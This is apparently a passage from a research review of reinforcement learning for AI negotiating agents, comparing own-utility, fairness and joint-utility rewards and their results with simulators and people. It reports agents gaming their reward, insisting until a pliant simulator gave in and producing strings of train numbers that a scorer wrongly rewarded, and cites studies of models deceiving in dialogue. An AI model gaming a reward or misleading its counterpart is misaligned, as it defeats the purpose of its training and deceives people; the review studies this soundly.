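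Language models can also mislead people without this kind of training. Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four kinds of dialogue and found deceptive behaviour in about 26% of turns, even when the instructions seemed benign. Training with a reward that penalised belief misalignment reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. A developer who wants an honest negotiator can therefore include the listener's beliefs in the reward, but needs a way to estimate them.

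### Why training favoured demands that people refuse

A short calculation explains most of this behaviour. Suppose the agent makes a single demand x, which its partner accepts or refuses. Let p(x) be the probability that the partner accepts, u(x) the agent's utility if it does, and d the no-deal payoff. The agent's expected reward is

p(x)·u(x) + (1 − p(x))·d

Training pushes the agent towards the demand that makes this as large as possible. The probabilities that count in training, however, are the simulator's. Here is an invented example in which the agent demands either 9 points or 6, and no deal is worth 0:

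| | Demand 9 points | Demand 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the simulator accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Expected points with the simulator | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Chance that a person accepts | 40% | 90% |
| Expected points with a person | 3.6 | 5.4 |

In this hypothetical example, an agent that demands 9 points reaches agreement 90% of the time with the simulator but 40% of the time with people. It learns to make that demand because it earns an average of 8.1 points in training. With people it averages 3.6, although demanding 6 would have earned it 5.4. The real gap was smaller, but the combined agent's agreement rate also fell, from 94.4% with the simulator to 57.2% with people.

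Going from 6 points to 9 makes a deal worth half as much again, so the tougher demand pays if the chance of acceptance stays above two thirds of what it was. With the simulator it stays at 95% of its previous level, and with people it drops to 44%. If the agent can adjust its demand continuously, it should stop where the derivative of the expected reward is zero:

p′(x)·(u(x) − d) + p(x)·u′(x) = 0

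This rearranges to u′(x)/(u(x) − d) = −p′(x)/p(x). The agent should keep raising its demand until increasing its gain over the no-deal payoff by another 1% would lower the chance of acceptance by 1%. If the simulator's acceptance rate hardly falls as demands rise, the agent will demand far too much.

A penalty for failing to agree wouldn't do much to fix this. In the example, the simulator so rarely refuses either demand that the agent would switch to demanding 6 from it only if ending without a deal scored below −48 points. With people's real acceptance rates, the agent would demand 6 even if ending without a deal scored 0, and would switch to 9 only if that outcome scored above 3.6.

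Changing the agent's reward for a deal could help more. Suppose the counterpart gets 2 points when the agent gets 9, and 7 points when the agent gets 6. A joint-utility reward would then favour the milder demand even against the simulator, by 12.35 expected points to 9.9. So the own-utility reward is also partly to blame. Under it, the agent's only reason for restraint is the risk of refusal, which the simulator hid. Later researchers also tried training against tougher partners.

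The calculation treats a negotiation as one demand and one answer, but in a real conversation the agent can repeat its demand. Suppose the simulator accepts a demand for 9 points 37% of the time, and each reply is a fresh random draw. An agent that makes the demand up to five times will succeed about 90% of the time, which is probably why the agents repeated themselves so much. A person who has refused the same demand three times is more likely to get annoyed than to change their mind.

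The simulator was so agreeable partly because of how language models choose words. Lewis and colleagues point out that accepting an offer is often more probable under the model than making a counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to agree. They also made the models favour likely words by squaring each word's probability and rescaling. Suppose the simulator would open its reply with "deal" 40% of the time and with each of six other words 10% of the time. After squaring and rescaling, it opens with "deal" 73% of the time. In an example from Lewis's slides, the imitation model replies "Sounds good to me!" to a counterpart who wants everything.

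### Why people turn down points

People often preferred 0 points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent. Responders in the ultimatum game make a similar choice when they reject low offers. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants accepted 25% of offers that gave them a tenth of the money and 99% of equal splits. At those rates, a proposer who demands 90% of the money averages 22.5% of it, and one who demands half averages 49.5%. *A Selfish Chatbot Still Does Not Win in the Ultimatum Game* (Baratgin, Beaunay and Jacquet, 2022) reports the equivalent result for a machine.

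These refusals depended on more than the size of the share. Participants in *Cooperative Behavior* were more willing to accept offers when the other player had contributed more to the pot, which suggests that they cared whether that player had a claim to the money. This consideration doesn't apply in DealOrNoDeal, where neither side has a better claim to the items.

However, a responder in the ultimatum game sees exactly how unequal the split is, while a person in DealOrNoDeal can't tell that the agent is about to score 10. They may instead be reacting to their own poor share, or to being ignored. Also, if the workers who tested the agents were paid like those who recorded the original dialogues, they lost points but no money by walking away from a mediocre deal. Someone buying a car, with money at stake, might put up with more stubbornness.

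The workers' belief that they were dealing with a person may also matter. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024), responders reject low offers significantly less often when they believe a computer made them. Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes a similar result for a split of 90 cents to 10. People might therefore accept tougher demands from an agent that discloses that it is an AI than they did from the agents of 2017.

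In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, however, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to forgo money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Negotiating agents are usually in that position, since they bargain for a principal. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people would reject unfair offers, giving up earnings, to teach an AI to be fair. A company that trains its negotiator on conversations with customers could therefore meet more resistance if the customers know about the training.

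Recent language models vary in how generously they bargain before this kind of training. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models propose splits both in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Only five offered more when refusal was possible, so the other five didn't adjust to p(x) as the calculation above recommends. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) documents some models that err toward generosity, offering the other side more than half. For an agent built on one of those, an own-utility reward would at first correct a weakness, and would cause trouble only once training had pushed the agent's demands past what people accept.

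## What changed when one system was trained on utility, fairness and length?

The 2017 agents were trained on only one reward, so their results can't show how a different reward would have changed their behavior. A 2018 study by He and colleagues trained copies of the same system on three different rewards: the agent's own utility, the equality of the two sides' utilities, and the number of messages in the conversation. Under all three, a negotiation that ended without agreement scored −1. On CraigslistBargain, the agents trained on their own utility got their full target price in the deals they closed, but they closed only 22% or 31% of their negotiations with people, depending on the version of the system.

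### Words and moves

One version writes its messages word by word, like the agents of 2017. The other first chooses a coarse move, such as "propose $50", and then finds a sentence to express it. Hand-written rules translate each incoming message into a move, and a neural network picks the next move from a short list that includes asking, proposing, countering and insisting. The system then searches the recorded human dialogues for a sentence that made that move in a similar context, and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the network that picks the move, so it can't damage the sentences.

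Both versions first learn by imitation and then practise against a frozen imitation model. He and colleagues also built an agent without reinforcement learning. It learns the usual order of moves from people, but a hand-written rule sets its prices halfway between the two sides' current proposals.

### Results with people

Paid online workers chatted either with one of the nine agents or with another worker. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. These are the results for CraigslistBargain:

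| Agent | Utility | Fairness | Agreement | Messages | Human-likeness | Own-utility reward with failures at −1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.07 | −0.14 | 91% | 10.2 | 4.3 | −0.15 |
| Imitation, words | −0.32 | −0.64 | 75% | 7.8 | 3.0 | −0.49 |
| Imitation, moves | 0.06 | −0.12 | 84% | 14.0 | 3.3 | −0.11 |
| Imitation plus compromise rule | 0.23 | −0.46 | 75% | 11.4 | 3.6 | −0.08 |
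| Own utility, words | 1.00 | −2.00 | 31% | 2.5 | 1.7 | −0.38 |
| Own utility, moves | 1.00 | −2.00 | 22% | 6.7 | 2.8 | −0.56 |
| Fairness, words | −0.62 | −1.24 | 75% | 9.4 | 1.8 | −0.72 |
| Fairness, moves | −0.28 | −0.56 | 68% | 7.1 | 3.0 | −0.51 |
| Length, words | −0.79 | −1.58 | 85% | 13.8 | 1.9 | −0.82 |
| Length, moves | 0.89 | −1.78 | 40% | 11.8 | 3.0 | −0.24 |

And these are the results for DealOrNoDeal:

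| Agent | Points, agent vs. person | Fairness | Agreement | Messages | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 vs. 5.3 | −0.2 | 78% | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Imitation, words | 4.7 vs. 5.0 | −0.3 | 70% | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Imitation, moves | 5.2 vs. 5.0 | −0.2 | 67% | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Imitation plus compromise rule | 5.2 vs. 5.2 | 0 | 72% | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Own utility, words | 2.9 vs. 1.8 | −1.1 | 33% | 10.4 | 1.7 |
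| Own utility, moves | 3.3 vs. 2.3 | −1.0 | 38% | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Fairness, words | 5.7 vs. 5.9 | −0.2 | 79% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Fairness, moves | 4.2 vs. 5.4 | −1.2 | 77% | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Length, words | 3.4 vs. 2.9 | −0.5 | 48% | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Length, moves | 2.5 vs. 3.1 | −0.6 | 54% | 11.0 | 2.5 |

The last column of the CraigslistBargain table is not in the paper. It is the agreement rate times the utility, minus the failure rate. This assumes that the utility column covers only agreed deals, which He and colleagues don't state, but the alternatives imply implausible prices. If the 1.00 average for the agent with 22% agreement counted failures as 0, its deals would have to average about 4.5. For the television listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $192, that means selling it for about $422 or buying it for about $45. If failures counted as −1, the deals would have to average about 8, which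 for a buyer means being paid to take the television.

The DealOrNoDeal points, on the other hand, seem to include failures as 0. An agent that refuses to budge is unlikely to average only 2.9 points in the deals it closes. If failures count as 0, its average per closed deal is 8.8 points, which is much more believable.

In every row, the values in the fairness columns match the gap between the two sides' average scores, not the average gap within a deal. An agent that won by a wide margin in half its deals and lost by the same margin in the rest would therefore get a perfect 0.

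### Insisting on the full price

The own-utility agents learned to name a price and stick to it. The word version almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The move version talked longer but also kept to its price, which frustrated many people.

With failures included, the move version averaged about −0.56 and the word version −0.38. Imitation over moves averaged −0.11, and the compromise rule −0.08. An agent that always settled halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target would have scored 0, better than any agent in the table. With these rewards, holding out for the target scores higher on average than settling halfway only if the other side gives in more than half the time.

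Training the move agent on its own utility made it much worse at earning utility from people. The word agent improved from −0.49 to −0.38, but the imitation agent it started from gave in easily. In one published chat, that imitation agent offered $52 for a fitness tracker listed at $60, then replied "yes, i can do that" when the seller asked for $60 again. The imitation agent that chose moves bought the same tracker for $49.

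On DealOrNoDeal, both versions lost nearly 2 points when trained on their own utility, compared with a loss of 0.4 in the 2017 experiments. He and colleagues used the 2017 code for the word version but left out the extra rounds of imitation during reinforcement learning. This may be one reason it reached a deal with people only half as often as the 2017 agent (33% against 67%).

The comparison between versions supports the view that bad English wasn't why people walked away. The move agent used sentences written by people, and workers rated it much more human-like than the word agent (2.8 against 1.7), but it closed fewer deals on CraigslistBargain and only slightly more on DealOrNoDeal.

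The agent with the compromise rule did well on both tasks without any reward. On CraigslistBargain, it splits the difference, rejects any offer worse than a fixed limit (70% of the listing price when it is the seller), and accepts the rest. On DealOrNoDeal, it estimates what the other side values. When the two sides disagree, it gives up the item that matters least to it relative to the other side and takes one that it thinks the other side doesn't want. People rated it the most human-like of the nine agents on both tasks.

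Anyone who knows the rule can exploit it. If a buyer offers $150 for the television and never raises the offer, a seller following the rule drops from $275 to $212.50 in one step. The seller would then accept any formal offer down to its limit of $192.50. The workers didn't know the rule, and most probably made concessions too.

### Did the agents optimise their rewards?

He and colleagues conclude that the agents trained over moves optimised their rewards while remaining reasonably human-like. One way to check this is to compare each trained agent with the imitation agent it started from, using the quantity it was trained to increase:

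| Trained on | Task and measure | Words, before → after | Moves, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | CraigslistBargain, failures at −1 | −0.49 → −0.38 | −0.11 → −0.56 |
| Own utility | DealOrNoDeal, points | 4.7 → 2.9 | 5.2 → 3.3 |
| Fairness | CraigslistBargain | −0.64 → −1.24 | −0.12 → −0.56 |
| Fairness | DealOrNoDeal | −0.3 → −0.2 | −0.2 → −1.2 |
| Length | CraigslistBargain, messages | 7.8 → 13.8 | 14.0 → 11.8 |
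| Length | DealOrNoDeal, messages | 5.0 → 9.2 | 7.0 → 11.0 |

When the agents negotiated with people, training moved them in the intended direction in only five of the twelve cases, and in only one of six for the move agents, which the claim is about. Some of these differences are small, and the paper gives significance tests only for human-likeness. Even so, the claim holds for the own-utility agents only if we ignore failed negotiations, and it mostly doesn't hold for fairness.

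The fairness agent that chose moves negotiated sensibly. On CraigslistBargain, it aimed for a price midway between the listing price and the buyer's target, and as a seller it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first. On DealOrNoDeal, it also waited for the other side's offer and sometimes changed its own afterwards, while other agents often repeated the same offer. Yet it scored 1.2 points less than people on DealOrNoDeal, and on average it also got the worse deal on CraigslistBargain.

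The fairness column compares averages, so the imitation agent's individual deals may have been less equal than its −0.12 suggests. The column does set a minimum for the true average gap, which is 0.56 for the fairness agent that chose moves and 1.24 for the one that chose words. Since a failed negotiation scored −1, the word agent would have received a higher fairness reward by never closing a deal.

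Part of the difficulty is that a seller can't see the buyer's target, which is 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. The fair price is therefore 75%, 85% or 95% of the listing price. If a seller always settles at 85%, its utility is 0.4, 0 or −2, for an average of −0.53. The loss is so large in the last case because the same error in dollars counts for more when the target is close to the listing price. A buyer sees both prices and can settle exactly at the midpoint, so an agent that plays both roles equally often would average about −0.27. The fairness agent that chose moves averaged −0.28, though the match may be a coincidence.

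The simulator is the other part of the explanation, because a habit that produces equal deals with it can produce very unequal ones with people. Suppose that simulated buyers with a target of $192 usually open at $192 and accept a counter-offer $41.50 higher. A seller agent that learns to add $41.50 to the opening price then sells at the midpoint of $233.50. But the person in the published television dialogue opened at $150. With the same habit, the agent would sell to that person for $191.50, which is just below the buyer's target and scores about −2 for fairness.

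He and colleagues also blame the simulator for the stubbornness of their own-utility agents, since it often agrees after a few turns of insistence.

### Training for longer conversations

The length reward produced two quite different agents. The word version repeated generic sentences until the other side submitted a price. In the fitness tracker chat, it twice told the seller that the item was "in good condition condition".

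The move version learned to ask questions, which made up 42.4% of its messages when it was the buyer, compared with 30.2% for the other agents. It also tended to wait for the other side to submit the formal offer, even after they had agreed on a deal, whereas the own-utility agent almost always submitted first.

Both tactics should prolong a conversation, yet the move version's CraigslistBargain conversations averaged 11.8 messages, compared with 14.0 for the imitation agent, probably because it also held out on price. It asked three times to buy the fitness tracker for $36, while the seller came down to $50. It then formally offered $36, and the negotiation failed. Arguing over price prolongs a conversation with a simulator for as long as the simulator keeps responding, but a person can leave. If failed conversations were about as long as successful ones, the move version's average length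 reward was about 4, compared with nearly 12 for the imitation agent.

The length reward does not depend on the price, and the two versions trained on it ended up at opposite extremes. The word version closed 85% of its negotiations, more than any other agent, but on very poor terms (a utility of −0.79). The move version closed 40% at a utility of 0.89. With failures included, it earned more utility than the move agent trained on utility. Similarly, the word agent trained on fairness won the most points for itself on DealOrNoDeal. Most of its offers were reasonable, and people accepted them quickly.

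These results suggest that the reward and the simulator both contributed to the failures of the own-utility agents. The simulator misled agents under all three rewards. But for every version and task, the own-utility agent had the lowest agreement rate of the three, while the fairness agents reached agreement in 68% to 79% of their negotiations.

### How training wears down language

On CraigslistBargain, reinforcement learning reduced the word agents to a handful of phrases. Three sentences made up 81.6% of the own-utility agent's messages, and three made up 100% of the messages from the fairness and length agents. On DealOrNoDeal, the typical word agent picked an offer and kept repeating a sentence such as "i need the ball."

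This collapse follows naturally from the update rule. Each success makes the agent more likely to reuse the sentences that led to it, and training then reinforces them again. The agent tries other sentences less and less, and none of the three rewards encourages variety.

The simplest remedy is to keep mixing in imitation, as Lewis and colleagues did, but this doesn't help enough. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) trained a word-level agent on DealOrNoDeal with the same mix of imitation and reinforcement updates. Its average reward against the simulator rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but the number of different messages it used across 200 test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The agent had learned to insist on the hat and the ball several times, because the simulator eventually gave in.

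More imitation can also limit the reward, as Zhao and colleagues found on a second task, in which an assistant gives travel information. Without imitation, the word-level agent learned to produce strings of train numbers and days that the scoring program wrongly rewarded. Adding one imitation update for every hundred reinforcement updates improved the language but limited the final score.

Another remedy is to penalise the agent for drifting from its starting model. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) used such a penalty for open-ended chat. The penalty kept the agents' language plausible but still let their style change. They became more polite and cheerful, presumably because people in the recorded conversations had responded well to that.

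A third option is to train only the choice of move. He et al. got much more human-like conversations this way, but people had to write the list of moves and the rules for recognising them. Yarats and Lewis avoided that work by having their model learn message types. Only 1% of its dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% when reinforcement learning, mixed with imitation, adjusted the whole model. Zhao et al. also trained an agent to choose among moves it had learned. The number of different messages it used rose from 58 to 202, and its reward against the simulator was nearly as high as the word-level agent's.

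Yarats and Lewis's results are also the best evidence that own-utility training can work with people. After reinforcement learning, their agent's average score with people rose from 5.42 to 6.26, while its language rating fell only from 3.68 to 3.60. Their word-by-word agent also improved, from 5.30 to 6.01. However, Yarats and Lewis don't give agreement rates or state whether failures count as 0. If the scores cover only agreed deals, they could hide the same problem as the perfect 1.00 on CraigslistBargain.

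*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a seller for CraigslistBargain without a simulator, using only the recorded human dialogues. A language model drafts five replies, and the system combines them with five possible prices. A second network, trained on the recordings to estimate how well replies tend to turn out, scores each combination. The language model keeps the replies fluent, and there is no simulated buyer to exploit. Verma and colleagues report better prices and more successful negotiations than with earlier reinforcement learning methods. But always sending the reply with the highest score still made the agent repetitive, so they had it choose at random, favouring replies with higher scores. An agent trained this way also can't learn how people react to tactics that nobody tried in the recordings.

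Large language models start out with far better English, but they still tend to repeat themselves. *FishBargain* (2025), which describes a bargaining assistant for sellers on an online flea market, notes that language models tend to use similar phrasing when they make the same move repeatedly. The assistant chooses the move separately from the wording and picks a persuasion technique at random each turn to vary the language.

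The sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained in 2026 began repeating phrases when training used larger steps, despite their drift penalty. After training with steps three times the standard size, the largest model began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% at the standard size. The smallest model, trained with steps ten times the standard size, began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", and 91.6% of its messages contained fragments of computer code.

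Training can still teach a model to insist. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small language model on several negotiation tasks, including Craigslist bargaining. After reinforcement learning, 13.3% of its Craigslist messages contained phrases such as "final offer" or "firm limit". Unlike in 2018, failures fell, from 4.5% of negotiations after imitation training to 0.5% after reinforcement learning.

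## Does counting the other side's payoff lead to better deals?

In work by He and colleagues, agents rewarded for fairness reached more deals with people than agents rewarded for their own utility, but those deals weren't especially equal. Other researchers have added the other side's payoff to the agent's own, rewarded the agent only for deals that waste no value, or rewarded it with the smaller of the two gains. Two agents trained on their total score usually find better deals. There is less evidence from negotiations with people, where most of the benefit seems to go to the person. A self-interested counterpart can also exploit a generous agent.

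### Training both sides on the total

Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents on their game with peppers, cherries and strawberries, in which each agent knows only its own item values. Both agents in a pair learned at the same time, with no imitation stage beforehand. In some pairs, each agent was rewarded for its own utility, and in others for the pair's joint utility.

On each turn, an agent could accept the other's latest offer, or make a new offer and send a message. The researchers opened or closed two channels, one that showed agents each other's offers and one that carried their messages. The messages were short strings of symbols that had no preset meaning and didn't commit the sender to anything. When the offer channel was closed, agents still made offers but couldn't see each other's, so accepting meant agreeing to an unknown split.

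The turn limit varied at random between 4 and 10. With a fixed limit, the first agent could wait until the end and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to take or leave, as in the ultimatum game.

This table gives the average joint score as a share of the highest possible:

| Reward | No communication | Free talk only | Visible offers and free talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
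| Joint utility | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Free talk helped only the agents with the joint reward. From their messages, a classifier could identify the second agent's item values 81% of the time, but the first agent's only 26% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second agent had become the speaker, while the first listened and made the offer. Between selfish agents, the figures were 25% and 21%, and most messages repeated a single symbol.

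The reward mattered more than communication. Even without communication, the prosocial pairs reached 95% of the best total, while the selfish pairs reached 77%. In a rough calculation where values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, giving each item to the agent that values it more earns about 6.8 points per item. If one agent takes everything, the average is 5 points, or 73% of the best total. If that agent keeps only the items it values at 6 or more and gives away the rest, the total rises to 93%, even though it knows nothing about the other agent's values. A joint reward encourages this because an item worth 3 to one agent is probably worth more to the other. Letting the prosocial pairs communicate removed most of the remaining loss.

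Selfish agents could negotiate when they saw each other's offers. Each opened with an ambitious offer, then lowered its demands, and ended up with more than half of the points available to it. Prosocial agents did worse when they could both see offers and talk freely than when they could only talk freely, which Cao and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

The same gap appears with language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had two agents divide ten coins over many rounds. In each round, each agent received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand valued each coin at 10 points, and the other valued each at 1. Each agent sent one message, and then both requested a number of coins at the same time. If their requests totaled more than ten, they shared the coins in proportion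 to what they had requested.

The best joint strategy in this game is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Qwen 2.5 models trained on their own points averaged 27.5 points per round, which is what two agents earn if both always ask for everything. Models trained on the sum of both players' points averaged 49.9 each, out of a possible 50.

### Why free talk failed between selfish agents

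The usual explanation comes from game theory. Suppose a message that means "I really want the peppers" persuades the listener to leave them. A speaker rewarded only for its own payoff gains from sending it whenever peppers are worth anything to it, so training makes it send the message in almost every game. The message then carries no information, and the listener learns to ignore it. With a joint reward, exaggerating sends the peppers to the agent that values them less and lowers the speaker's own reward, so training favors honest messages.

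The experiment also made free talk unusually hard to use. When offers were hidden, an agent couldn't refuse a greedy one, so a selfish agent did best by asking for everything, regardless of the messages. The agents learned to do this, and whichever one's offer went through took the whole pile. Talk doesn't seem to have helped much when offers were visible either. The middle half of the selfish pairs' results ranged from 81% to 95% of the best possible total, with or without talk.

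Cao and colleagues suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), theoretical results imply only that meaningful communication isn't guaranteed when incentives differ. Bargainers' interests also partly overlap. For example, an agent that cares only about hats can gain by honestly offering to give up the balls.

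The finding may not carry over to language models either, since they can already use language when this training begins. In the coin game, models rewarded for their own points still reported their hands honestly, but then asked for all the coins, so the honesty did not help. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 on its own points in DealOrNoDeal. The share of messages containing lies, impossible proposals or contradictions fell from 27% to 6%, probably because the model made fewer mistakes.

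### Do people get better deals?

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each side. The agents exchange offers that mark every clause as in or out, without using language, and they have a deal when one side repeats the other's offer.

The selfish agents' reward was their own score from the deal. The "prosocial" agents also received their own score, but only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and gave both sides a positive score. Any other deal earned them −0.5. Both types of agent received −0.5 if they failed to agree. The counterpart's payoff was therefore a condition for receiving that score, whereas Cao and colleagues added it to the reward.

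How prosocial the agents became also depended on their training partner. Those trained against a selfish partner learned to concede less than those trained against a prosocial one. A fifth agent, trained on the joint score, chose at each step which of the other four to follow. It learned to start selfishly and become more generous.

Thirty-eight of the researchers' colleagues then negotiated with all five agents:

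| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agreement | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Joint score, mixing the four | All four | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A score of 1 means the maximum of 12 points, and failures seem to count as 0. In a simple baseline from the same paper, the two sides include only the clauses that both want. Each side should then average 0.5, which matches the 0.50 reported in the paper.

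The prosocial agents scored at most 0.04 lower than the selfish agents, while people scored 0.13 to 0.23 higher against the prosocial agents than against the selfish ones. If each failure is penalized by 0.5, as it was in training, the prosocial agents also score higher themselves, at 0.52 and 0.53 compared with 0.45 and 0.47 for the selfish agents.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference in agreement, because the researchers rewarded people for each game in which they outscored the agent. Someone about to lose had little reason to accept a deal, and people who agreed to one with the selfish agents usually lost.

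Liao and colleagues got the opposite result for agreement. They had GPT-3.5 play 500 games of DealOrNoDeal against itself, fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards, and repeated this ten times. They rewarded one version for its own points and another for both players' combined points. After ten rounds, the own-points version reached agreement with people in 76.5% of games, compared with 64.0% for the joint version. The joint version also reached fewer Pareto-optimal deals with people than the own-points version (38% of games versus 49%), although it had reached far more in self-play (90% versus 46%).

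However, these failures probably have little to do with generosity. Neither side can walk away in this version of the game. Once one player submits a split, the other must submit one too, and the game fails if the two splits don't match. The joint version produced much longer dialogues, and people sometimes didn't read long messages to the end.

The 64.0% also comes from a model whose performance had already peaked. The joint version's average score with people was highest, at 11.6, before the tenth round. Since even perfect play averages about 15, it must have reached agreement in at least roughly 77% of games at that point.

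In the joint version of the game, people earned $0.20 for each point either side scored, so they had the same goal as the agent. The experiment therefore does not show how a joint-utility agent fares with people who want points for themselves.

Liao and colleagues also tried subtracting the other side's points from the reward. The resulting models routinely failed to reach deals with people in preliminary tests, and training didn't improve their results against GPT-4. These results are unsurprising, because when both sides want to beat each other by as much as possible, one of them always does at least as well by refusing to agree.

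### A fairer seller that earned more

Shea and Yu tested their fairness reward on the used-car sale described earlier, where an even split means a price of $13,000. The reward turns negative when the seller gets less than an even share.

Only a small network in the system learns from this reward. It is trained on 200 simulated stretches of negotiation to estimate how well an offer would turn out under the reward. At each turn, GPT-3.5 suggests five good offers, and a tree search uses the network's estimates to look ahead at possible replies. The seller makes the offer that scores highest in the search, and GPT-3.5 puts it into words. Choosing from a language model's suggestions helps the seller avoid offers no person would make, such as a car price with odd cents.

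Shea and Yu measured fairness by dividing the difference between the buyer's and seller's gains by the $1,000 surplus and putting a minus sign in front. A sale at $13,100 gives the seller $600 and the buyer $400, so it scores −0.2. They ran 100 simulated sales for each seller, and then had 30 people bargain with both sellers.

| Seller | Buyer | Average price | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
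| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | $12,968 | −0.57 |
| Fairness-trained | GPT-4 | $13,062 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | People | $12,702 | −0.61 |
| Fairness-trained | People | $13,032 | −0.30 |

GPT-4's two fairness scores are similar, but for different reasons. Against the simulated buyer, its average price was almost exactly the even price of $13,000, but it scored badly because individual prices were scattered widely on both sides. With people, its average price was $298 too low. That alone implies an average gap of about 0.60, so nearly all the inequality came from selling too cheaply.

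The fairness-trained seller therefore also did better for itself, gaining $532 per sale with people, compared with $202 for GPT-4. In one published conversation, it opened at $14,750 and dropped to $13,500 and then $13,250 before accepting $13,000. In another, GPT-4 opened at $13,000, dropped to $12,800 when the buyer offered $12,000, and then accepted $12,500, which left it with no gain. Participants complained that GPT-4 was too easy to bargain with.

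Shea and Yu compared a seller trained to bargain with one that gave in too readily. The comparison is useful because a developer might expect fairness to cost the seller money. But they didn't train a seller on its own gain, so the experiment can't show that fairness is the better objective. Some of the improvement may not come from the reward, because a version without the search, and so presumably without the trained network, already scored −0.36 in the simulated sales.

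The experiment also can't show an effect on agreement. Shea and Yu removed conversations in which a person walked away from a deal that would have given them a gain, because they considered this irrational or a misunderstanding. This filter removed conversations only from the GPT-4 condition, so the fairness-trained seller may have driven away no more people than GPT-4 did, but they don't report how many they removed. They also removed conversations in which either seller agreed to a price below its reservation price.

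People rated the two sellers about equally, at 4.10 and 3.97 out of 5 for negotiating skill and 3.93 and 3.97 for human-likeness. A fairer price evidently didn't make the seller seem much better to bargain with, although the fairness-trained seller was also at a disadvantage because an older model wrote its messages.

### Conflicts over values

A joint reward can also apply where there is nothing to divide. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas. In one example, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent must defend the client's confidentiality, and the other must seek justice for the prisoner. The model argues against a frozen copy of itself for up to seven rounds.

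A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether the negotiators have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, it scores the plan from 0 to 5 for how well it expands everyone's knowledge, power, vitality and concern for others, an ideal the researchers call Collective Agency. If they haven't, the reward is 0. Agreement rose from about 92% to 97% in training and from about 91% to 97% on the evaluation dilemmas, where the average number of rounds needed also fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another judge, GPT-5.2, rated the trained model's handling of conflicts above the original's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the answers.

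These agreements differ from a sale in three ways. A seller who drops the price by $500 is $500 worse off, but an agent arguing for confidentiality loses nothing by giving way. The prompts also tell each agent to consider the other's objective, so even the untrained model is not a tough opponent. Finally, a judge can't check a plan as reliably as a program can check a price. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the plans with the same instructions, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 28% of the time.

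The reward doesn't measure how well the plan serves each side's objective. Faster agreement could mean that the agents learned to combine their goals, or that one learned to give in early. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect premature compromise. They also didn't test the model with people. I therefore don't read the rise in agreement as evidence about bargaining over money.

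### Can others exploit a generous agent?

The case for counting the counterpart's payoff has become stronger as models have improved. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current models reached agreement easily across 160 simulated buying and selling tasks, but their deals were often wasteful or lopsided. Claude's deals came close to the highest possible total payoff in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. Only 8.5% and 8.1%, respectively, were also fair. A reward based only on the agent's own payoff doesn't directly target either problem. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used contracts with terms that the two sides valued differently, so good trades could benefit both, but their reward counted only the seller's share.

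The main objection is that generosity is safe only among the generous. The coin game shows this clearly. Piche and colleagues paired agents with different training and recorded their average points per round:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | Own utility | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint utility | Joint utility | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint utility | Own utility | 17.5 | 50.6 |
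| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Own utility | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal | Joint utility | 44.9 | 37.1 |

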